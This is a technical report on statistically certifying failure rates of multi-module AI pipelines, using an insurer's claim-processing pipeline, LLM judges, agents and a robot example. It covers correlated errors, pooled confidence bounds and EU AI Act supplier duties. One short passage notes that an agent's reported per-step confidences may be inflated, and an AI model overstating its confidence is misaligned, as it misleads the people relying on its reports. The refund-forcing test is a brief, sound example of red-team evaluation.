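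Shared mistakes can corrupt the audit if the insurer uses a language model to decide which outputs are failures. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B, which had no answer key, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A Clopper-Pearson limit based on such a judge's labels bounds the rate of failures the judge flags, which may be well below the true failure rate.

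Even moderate agreement among modules can undo the benefit of having many of them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a different language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake, but the gap shows that the models' rankings were far from independent.

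### From one step of an agent to the next

An agent that works in steps is a chain whose modules usually all run on the same model and read each other's output. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, work out how much dependence matters at each step. Suppose a step succeeds with probability p overall and all the earlier steps succeed with probability R. If the correlation between these two events is ρ, the chance that the step succeeds after a clean start is

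q = p + ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R)/R).

With p = 95% and ρ = 0.1, q is 95.7% when R is 90% and 97.2% when R is 50%. A weak correlation therefore raises q more late in a long run, when fewer runs are still error-free.

The measured dependence varied with the task. When models answered chains of questions, Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, where the reasoning steps shared a context. Even there, the interval barely excluded zero, and they had not corrected for testing four conditions. The evidence was clearer in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks where the agent sees the result of each action. Step successes were positively linked for both models tested. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' separate success rates always underestimated the chance of an error-free run, as expected under positive dependence.

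The direction changes if the agent can retry a step. A step with one retry is a redundant pair, because it fails only if both attempts fail. Two attempts by the same model at the same problem are unlikely to be independent, so an insurer who multiplies their failure rates will probably be too optimistic.

Many agents also report their confidence at each step. Positive dependence between steps makes the product of accurate per-step success rates lower than the run's true success rate. So if the product of the reported confidences is far above the true rate, positive dependence can't be the cause, and it is more likely that the agent's reports are too high.

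### When the errors add up

Positive dependence between modules helps a chain that fails whenever any module does, but it can hurt a system that adds the modules' errors together. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) simulates a robot that must cross the path of a moving obstacle. One module estimates the obstacle's position and another its velocity, and the robot combines the estimates to predict where the obstacle will be in three seconds. The errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3 metres for position and 0.2 metres per second for velocity, which grows to 0.6 metres over three seconds.

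Baral kept both modules' accuracy fixed and changed only the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.67 metres. With a correlation of +0.9 it is 0.88 metres, because the errors tend to push in the same direction, and with −0.9 it is 0.35 metres, because they tend to cancel. A 95% interval that assumed independence contained the true position 86.5% of the time at +0.9 and 99.98% of the time at −0.9, although the modules' certificates were identical in both cases.

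Pass/fail records on the same inputs wouldn't have shown the difference either, because large position errors coincide with large velocity errors equally often at +0.9 and −0.9. Only the relative signs of the errors differ, so the robot's builder needs the signed errors to predict the combined error.

The robot stopped whenever it estimated the risk of collision at 5% or more. Baral ran 30,000 crossings for each combination of correlation and method:

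| How the robot combined the errors | Collisions per 10,000, at +0.9 | Steps spent stopped, at +0.9 | Collisions per 10,000, at −0.9 | Steps spent stopped, at −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed independence | 39.7 | 12.4 | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| Used the true correlation | 8.7 | 14.9 | 164.0 | 6.7 |
| Estimated it from 1,000 joint cases | 7.7 | 15.4 | 160.3 | 6.7 |
| Used a bound without joint data | 7.3 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

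Joint calibration restored the intervals' coverage to about 95% at both correlations, but it prevented collisions only at +0.9. At −0.9 it made them almost a hundred times as frequent, because the robot's predictions were more accurate than the independence assumption implied, and correcting for this made the robot stop less. Baral attributes the low collision rate under independence to excessive caution. Someone who wants that caution can set it explicitly by lowering the risk threshold. In separate runs at +0.9 that used the true correlation, lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% reduced collisions from 11.7 to 1.7 per 10,000.

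The bound without joint data assumes that the errors are perfectly correlated. When the correlation is +0.9, this is only slightly conservative, but at −0.9 the robot spent more than twice as long stopped as it needed to. Even this bound assumes that the two errors are jointly normal, and it gives a 95% interval of ±1.76 metres. Splitting the allowed 5% chance of a miss between the two errors protects against every possible form of dependence, but widens the interval to about ±2 metres.

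Estimating the correlation took few joint cases. With 250, the estimated intervals came within two percentage points of 95% coverage in over 92% of 400 repetitions, and with 1,000 they did so nearly every time. These estimates also assume a normal distribution. With 250 cases, ordinary conformal calibration on the combined error, which needs no such assumption, would come within the same two points roughly 86% of the time.

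Baral chose the correlations of ±0.9 to illustrate the possible effects of dependence, so they aren't evidence that the modules of real robots are that strongly correlated.

### Borrowing a correlation for a new system

Suppose the insurer has two fraud monitors that each miss 1% of fraudulent claims. It has no joint records, so it uses a correlation from Li's experiments. The average correlation on one dataset was 0.01, which implies that 0.02% of fraudulent claims would get past both monitors. The average on the other was 0.58, which implies 0.58%, or 29 times as many. Both averages came from the same six language models, so even a correlation measured on the insurer's own models could be badly wrong for its claims if it was measured on other data.

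The choice of correlation matters much less for a chain of two modules that each fail on 1% of letters. The chain would fail on 1.98% of letters with the lower correlation and 1.42% with the higher one. The insurer can avoid the choice by certifying the union bound of 2%. Certifying 1.42% without joint records would be a mistake, because positive dependence is common in these experiments but not guaranteed.

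The experiments give reason to expect redundant modules to share some failures, especially if they run on the same model. Using different models is a reasonable precaution, but differences in model or vendor don't justify certifying a miss rate below the 1% that holds without joint records.

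## When is it worth certifying modules separately?

Suppose the insurer wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that something goes wrong on fewer than 1% of letters, and that testing finds no failures. Testing the three modules together takes 299 letters, while three separately issued certificates take 1,227 letters per module. If the developers hand over their test records and the insurer evaluates them together, 300 letters per module are enough. Which route needs the least testing overall depends on how often the insurer swaps modules and on what their owners are willing to share.

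### Three ways to certify 1%

In a joint audit, the insurer runs the whole pipeline on n letters. If the pipeline fails on 1% of letters or more, the probability that it makes no errors on the n letters is at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299.

For separate certificates, the insurer splits the 1% risk and the 5% chance of error three ways, as in section two, so each developer has to certify a risk of at most 0.333% with 98.33% confidence. That requires (1 − 1/300)ⁿ to be at most 1/60, which takes 1,227 clean letters.

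To pool the records, the insurer asks how likely it is that all three tests would come out clean if the modules' failure rates p₁, p₂ and p₃ added up to 1% or more. If the developers tested on independent samples of n letters each, the probability is

(1 − p₁)ⁿ × (1 − p₂)ⁿ × (1 − p₃)ⁿ.

For a given sum, this product is largest when the three rates are equal, so it is at most (1 − 1/300)³ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 300. The insurer can then conclude that the three rates add up to less than 1%, and by the union bound the pipeline's failure rate is below 1% too.

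| Route | Clean letters needed | Module runs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint audit | 299 in total | 897 |
| Separate certificates | 1,227 per module | 3,681 |
| Pooled test records | 300 per module | 900 |

Pooling needs about a quarter as many letters as separate certificates do, mainly because no single test has to be convincing on its own. To be certified, a pipeline with a failure rate above 1% would need good results by chance in all three tests.

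The rest of the saving comes from not splitting the confidence. The insurer can also avoid that split without pooling if it sets the 0.333% limit in advance and certifies the pipeline only when all three modules pass. A pipeline above 1% has at least one module above 0.333%, and that module has at most a 5% chance of a clean test on 898 letters. Splitting the confidence is still necessary if all the certificates must be right at once, for example because other buyers will combine the modules differently.

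A test that tolerates no failures can also reject a good pipeline. Suppose each module fails on 0.033% of letters and no two fail on the same letter, so the pipeline fails on 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. It would have a 74% chance of passing either one of the joint audit and the pooled test, but only a 29% chance of passing all three separate tests.

If the audit finds a failure, the insurer can't keep testing until the result looks good enough, because the usual limits hold only if the sample size was fixed in advance. It could plan from the start to allow one failure, which raises the joint audit to 473 letters. Bhardwaj and colleagues also offer a certificate that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. In their checks, its false certification rate was at most 4.7%.

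### What pooling assumes

Reliability engineers have long combined tests of separate parts in this way. *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980) traces the first significant work to Robert Buehler in 1957. Buehler's method ranks all possible test results from worst to best. The confidence limit is the lowest system reliability at which the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one exceeds the permitted chance of error.

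Zhaohui Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives an example with two parts that passed six and eight tests without a failure. (This is not the Li who ran the intrusion-detection experiments.) Multiplying separate limits for the parts certifies a system reliability of 41.7% at 90% confidence, while Buehler's method certifies 68.1%. The second figure is 0.1^(1/6), where 0.1 is the chance of error allowed at 90% confidence. It depends only on the smaller sample because, in the worst case, the part with eight tests never fails and all system failures come from the part with six. Extra tests of one module therefore don't make up for too few tests of another.

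Buehler bounds the product of the parts' reliabilities, which equals the system's reliability only if the parts fail independently in use. The insurer doesn't need that assumption because it bounds the sum of the failure rates instead, and that bound holds however the failures coincide. In the 1% example, the insurer needs 300 letters per module instead of 299.

Pooling assumes that the *test samples* are independent, meaning that a clean result for one module doesn't make a clean result for another more likely. They might not be if the developers drew their letters from the same claimants. In the worst case, the three tests would always come out clean together, and modules whose failure rates add up to 1% would pass 300-letter tests with a probability of 37% instead of 5%. The insurer would need 898 letters per module to bring this back to 5%. But if the developers used exactly the same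 letters and kept the case numbers, the insurer can treat their records as a joint audit.

The calculation is harder when tests do contain failures, but there is a shortcut if the sample sizes are equal. The insurer pools the tests into one large sample, computes the Clopper-Pearson limit and multiplies it by the number of modules. This is valid because, for a given sum of failure rates, a total number of failures this low is most likely when the rates are equal.

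In the earlier example, each module failed on 35 of its own 1,000 letters. Pooling these results gives 105 failures in 3,000 tests and a certified failure rate of at most 12.3%, compared with 15% from separate certificates and 8.5% from a joint audit of the same size. Pooling removes much of the sampling slack but leaves the identification gap, so the limit can't fall below 10.5%. When there are no failures, a joint audit can't find any overlap between them, which is why the two routes need almost the same amount of testing in the 1% example.

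When the parts have been tested different numbers of times, Harris and Soms justify an approximation that converts the separate tests into an equivalent number of complete runs. In one of their examples, three parts have 10, 12 and 30 tests, with three failures for the second part and none for the others. The observed reliabilities multiply to 75%, which corresponds to 2.5 failures in 10 complete runs. The exact lower limit on the system's reliability, at 90% confidence, is between 50.0% and 52.5%.

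Finding an exact limit generally requires searching all combinations of reliabilities, and stopping the search early gives a figure that is too optimistic. In the example with six and eight tests, stopping at a reliability of 85% for each part would give 72.25% instead of 68.1%. Zhaohui Li's algorithm avoids this by keeping a proven lower bound throughout the search and reporting that bound.

### Five versions of every module

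Suppose the insurer can choose among five retrievers, five extractors and five decision modules. These 15 modules can form 125 pipelines. A fresh joint audit of every pipeline takes 37,375 letters, while separate certificates take 18,405 and pooled records take 4,500. The saving shrinks with fewer versions. Pooling saves letters when there are at least two versions of each module, but separately issued certificates do so only when there are at least four.

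The saving depends on each certificate remaining valid when the upstream modules change. As discussed earlier, a certificate remains valid if the developer tested the module on reference inputs and upstream modules count as successful only when their outputs match those inputs exactly. If a decision module's certificate holds only for the outputs of one particular retriever and extractor, the five decision modules need 125 certificates between them. The five retrievers and five extractors bring the total to 135, which is more than the number of joint audits the certificates would replace.

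Joint testing can also reuse work. If exact matches are realistic, each of the 15 modules can process the same 299 letters once, with the decision modules given the correct clause and amount, for a total of 4,485 module runs. The insurer can then audit any of the 125 pipelines by combining the pass/fail columns of its three modules and counting the letters on which at least one failed.

An insurer that picks one of the 125 pipelines after seeing the results has to correct for that choice, because the pipeline it picks may have passed by luck. For all 125 conclusions to hold at once with 95% confidence, the shared set has to grow from 299 letters to 779. If the developers certify the modules separately, each module needs 1,709 letters instead of 1,227.

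With a shared test set, joint evidence therefore requires no more computing than pooled records, and far fewer letters. Separate testing is worthwhile mainly when the developers can't coordinate, for instance because they work in different years or can't let anyone else see their test data.

### What an update costs

Suppose the extractor's developer releases a new version after a joint audit. The insurer can't apply the audit's result to the new pipeline, because the failures were counted on the old one. If the modules had been certified separately, only the extractor would need a new certificate, provided the certificates for the retriever and the decision module hold for reference inputs.

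The insurer can still reuse part of the joint audit. If all 299 letters were clean, the retriever and the decision module had no failures on them either. Pooling this result with a clean test of the new extractor on 299 fresh letters again certifies a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

Replacing a module weakens the guarantee more if the earlier audit found failures. Suppose the old pipeline failed on 70 of 1,000 letters, which certified a failure rate of at most 8.5%, and the new extractor fails on 35 of 1,000 fresh letters. If the insurer kept only the total of 70, it can't subtract the old extractor's failures or tell which letters both the new extractor and another module would fail on. Pooling the two counts certifies only that the failure rate is at most 12.3%.

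With a full log, the insurer can run the new extractor on the original 1,000 letters, replace the old column and count again. This restores the advantage of joint access and takes only 1,000 extractor runs. The new version's developer must not have seen those letters or tuned the module to earlier results on them. Testing more versions this way also raises the chance that a bad one passes. Keeping the total chance of a false certificate at 5% over ten versions increases the number of letters needed for a clean audit at the 1% limit from 299 to 528.

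Srivastava proposes rules for deciding which evidence an update affects. Each test record lists the components it depends on and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a critical dependency changes, a small patch calls for a review, a minor update calls for a new test, and a major update invalidates the record. A joint audit depends critically on all three modules, so by default a major update to any of them invalidates it. A single module's certificate has fewer dependencies, so updates affect it less often. The rules don't cover small patches that add up to a large change, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set a limit for these.

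### Very rare failures

Testing without failures gets expensive quickly as the target falls:

| Target for the pipeline | Joint audit | Separate certificates, per module |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,227 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 12,300 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 122,800 |

Pooling needs about as many letters per module as the joint audit needs in total. To certify a failure rate of one in a million, either route takes about three million clean letters, each with a correct answer to compare against. Aerospace engineers met the same difficulty in the 1960s. *On Confidence Limits for the Performance of a System* (Saunders, 1967) discusses rocket components too reliable to fail in the time available for testing, and assumes that component lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. A distribution-free certificate can't use such an assumption to make up for missing data.

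Breaking a rare failure into steps doesn't necessarily make it easier to certify. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) considers systems that lose a relevant item only if all of their detectors miss it. A tester can certify each new detector on the items that the earlier ones missed and multiply the resulting limits. But as the system improves, the later detectors become hard to certify because fewer missed items remain to test them on.

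The insurer's two fraud monitors have the same problem. Suppose the first misses 10 of 1,000 known fraudulent claims and the second catches all 10. Splitting the allowed 5% error between the two steps gives upper limits on the miss rate of 1.8% for the first monitor and 31% for the second on claims the first missed. Multiplying these limits certifies that at most 0.56% of fraudulent claims get past both monitors. Testing the monitors together and finding that none of the 1,000 claims got past both certifies a tighter limit of 0.30%.

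Srivastava's R-BED procedure requires the assessor to fix the acceptable failure rate before testing. A claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is at or below that threshold. Otherwise the evidence is too thin and the claim is "unresolved", which the procedure does not treat as safe. In an invented example, none of 25 attempts to force an excessive refund succeeds, but the upper limit is 13.7% and the permitted rate is 10%, so the claim is unresolved. In a retest, none of 60 attempts succeeds, which gives an upper limit of 6.0%, so the claim is supported.

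If the insurer had only 150 clean letters, it could certify only that the failure rate is at most 2.0%, so its claim of 1% would be unresolved. R-BED doesn't allow normal deployment while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. It allows a restricted trial if another safeguard, enforced outside the model and tested for effectiveness, keeps the harm from reaching people. Processing only a small share of insurance claims doesn't meet this condition, although it limits how many people are affected. If the evidence doesn't support any defensible limit, the assessor must record that explicitly and may not enter the risk as zero.

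### Joint evidence from closed modules

Owners can provide joint evidence without revealing their models, code or raw scores, because pass/fail records on the same letters are enough to audit a finished pipeline. However, someone has to supply a common set of letters with case numbers.

| What the owners provide | What others learn | What the insurer can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests and failures, from independent samples | Each module's failure rate | The pooled bound, with no credit for overlap |
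| Pass/fail bits for shared, numbered letters | Which letters each module fails on | The failure rate of any combination of the modules |
| Outputs or bits, to a trusted auditor who publishes one count | The auditor sees everything submitted; the insurer sees only the count | The failure rate of the audited pipeline |
| Bits, entered into a secure computation of the count | Only the count | The failure rate of the audited pipeline |

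With the figures from the earlier example, the insurer can certify 12.3% under the first row and 8.5% under each of the other three. Joint recalibration would still require raw scores.

Pass/fail bits are the most useful in the long run, because the insurer can replace one module's column after an update. They also reveal the most about a module's weaknesses. An insurer with both the letters and the bits can see, for instance, that an extractor fails on a particular kind of handwriting, which its owner may not want a competitor or a fraudster to find out.

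A trusted auditor can keep such details confidential. The auditor sends each owner the letters without the correct answers, collects the outputs, grades them and publishes the number of letters on which at least one module failed. If exact matches aren't realistic, the auditor can also pass the actual outputs from one owner's module to the next. Srivastava's procedure gives the highest of its four independence levels to an outside party that doesn't depend commercially on the result.

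Secure computation replaces the auditor with a cryptographic protocol. Each owner splits every bit into random-looking pieces and distributes them among the participants. The participants calculate with the pieces and reconstruct only the final count, so nobody sees another owner's bits. But the protocol can't verify that the bits are correct, so an owner who grades its own module could enter a pass for every letter.

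The count may also reveal more than the owners expect. If it is zero, everyone learns that every module passed on every letter. If the participants compute one count for the retriever and extractor and another for all three modules, the difference is the number of letters on which only the decision module failed.

The certificates in Li's intrusion-detection study and in the four-agent experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues came from matched pass/fail records. In each case one research team held all the records, so neither experiment tested whether separate owners would cooperate.

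A buyer may also want to check a certificate without repeating the tests. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches machine-checkable proofs to calculations made around a language model. Its 22 certificate types together compile in about ten seconds on ordinary hardware. They cover properties such as whether an answer contradicts its sources, not failure rates. A similar proof could confirm that an auditor calculated a limit correctly from a count, but not that the letters were a fair sample. Koomullil likewise lists independent sampling among the assumptions that the proofs can't remove.

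### What EU law requires of suppliers

Under Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording, which comes from an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026.

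The duty does not apply to suppliers who make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. Suppliers of general-purpose AI models still need an agreement, even if the licence is open. The exemption probably matters little for joint testing, since the insurer can run an openly available component on its own letters without the supplier's help.

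The duty does not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the political agreement behind the amendment, the obligations in this chapter of the Act start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I.

Article 25(4) doesn't mention failure rates, shared test cases or matched records. An insurer with a high-risk system could argue that it needs joint test data to comply, but the article leaves the details to the insurer's separate agreement with each supplier. The article does not require two suppliers to test their modules on the same inputs.

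Article 25(2) is more specific about testing, but it covers a different situation, where another company becomes the provider of an existing AI system, for example by changing the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give targeted technical access for testing and validation. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

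An insurer that wants joint evidence therefore has to negotiate for it. The agreement could require each supplier to run its module on the insurer's numbered letters before every release and return the outputs to the insurer or an auditor.
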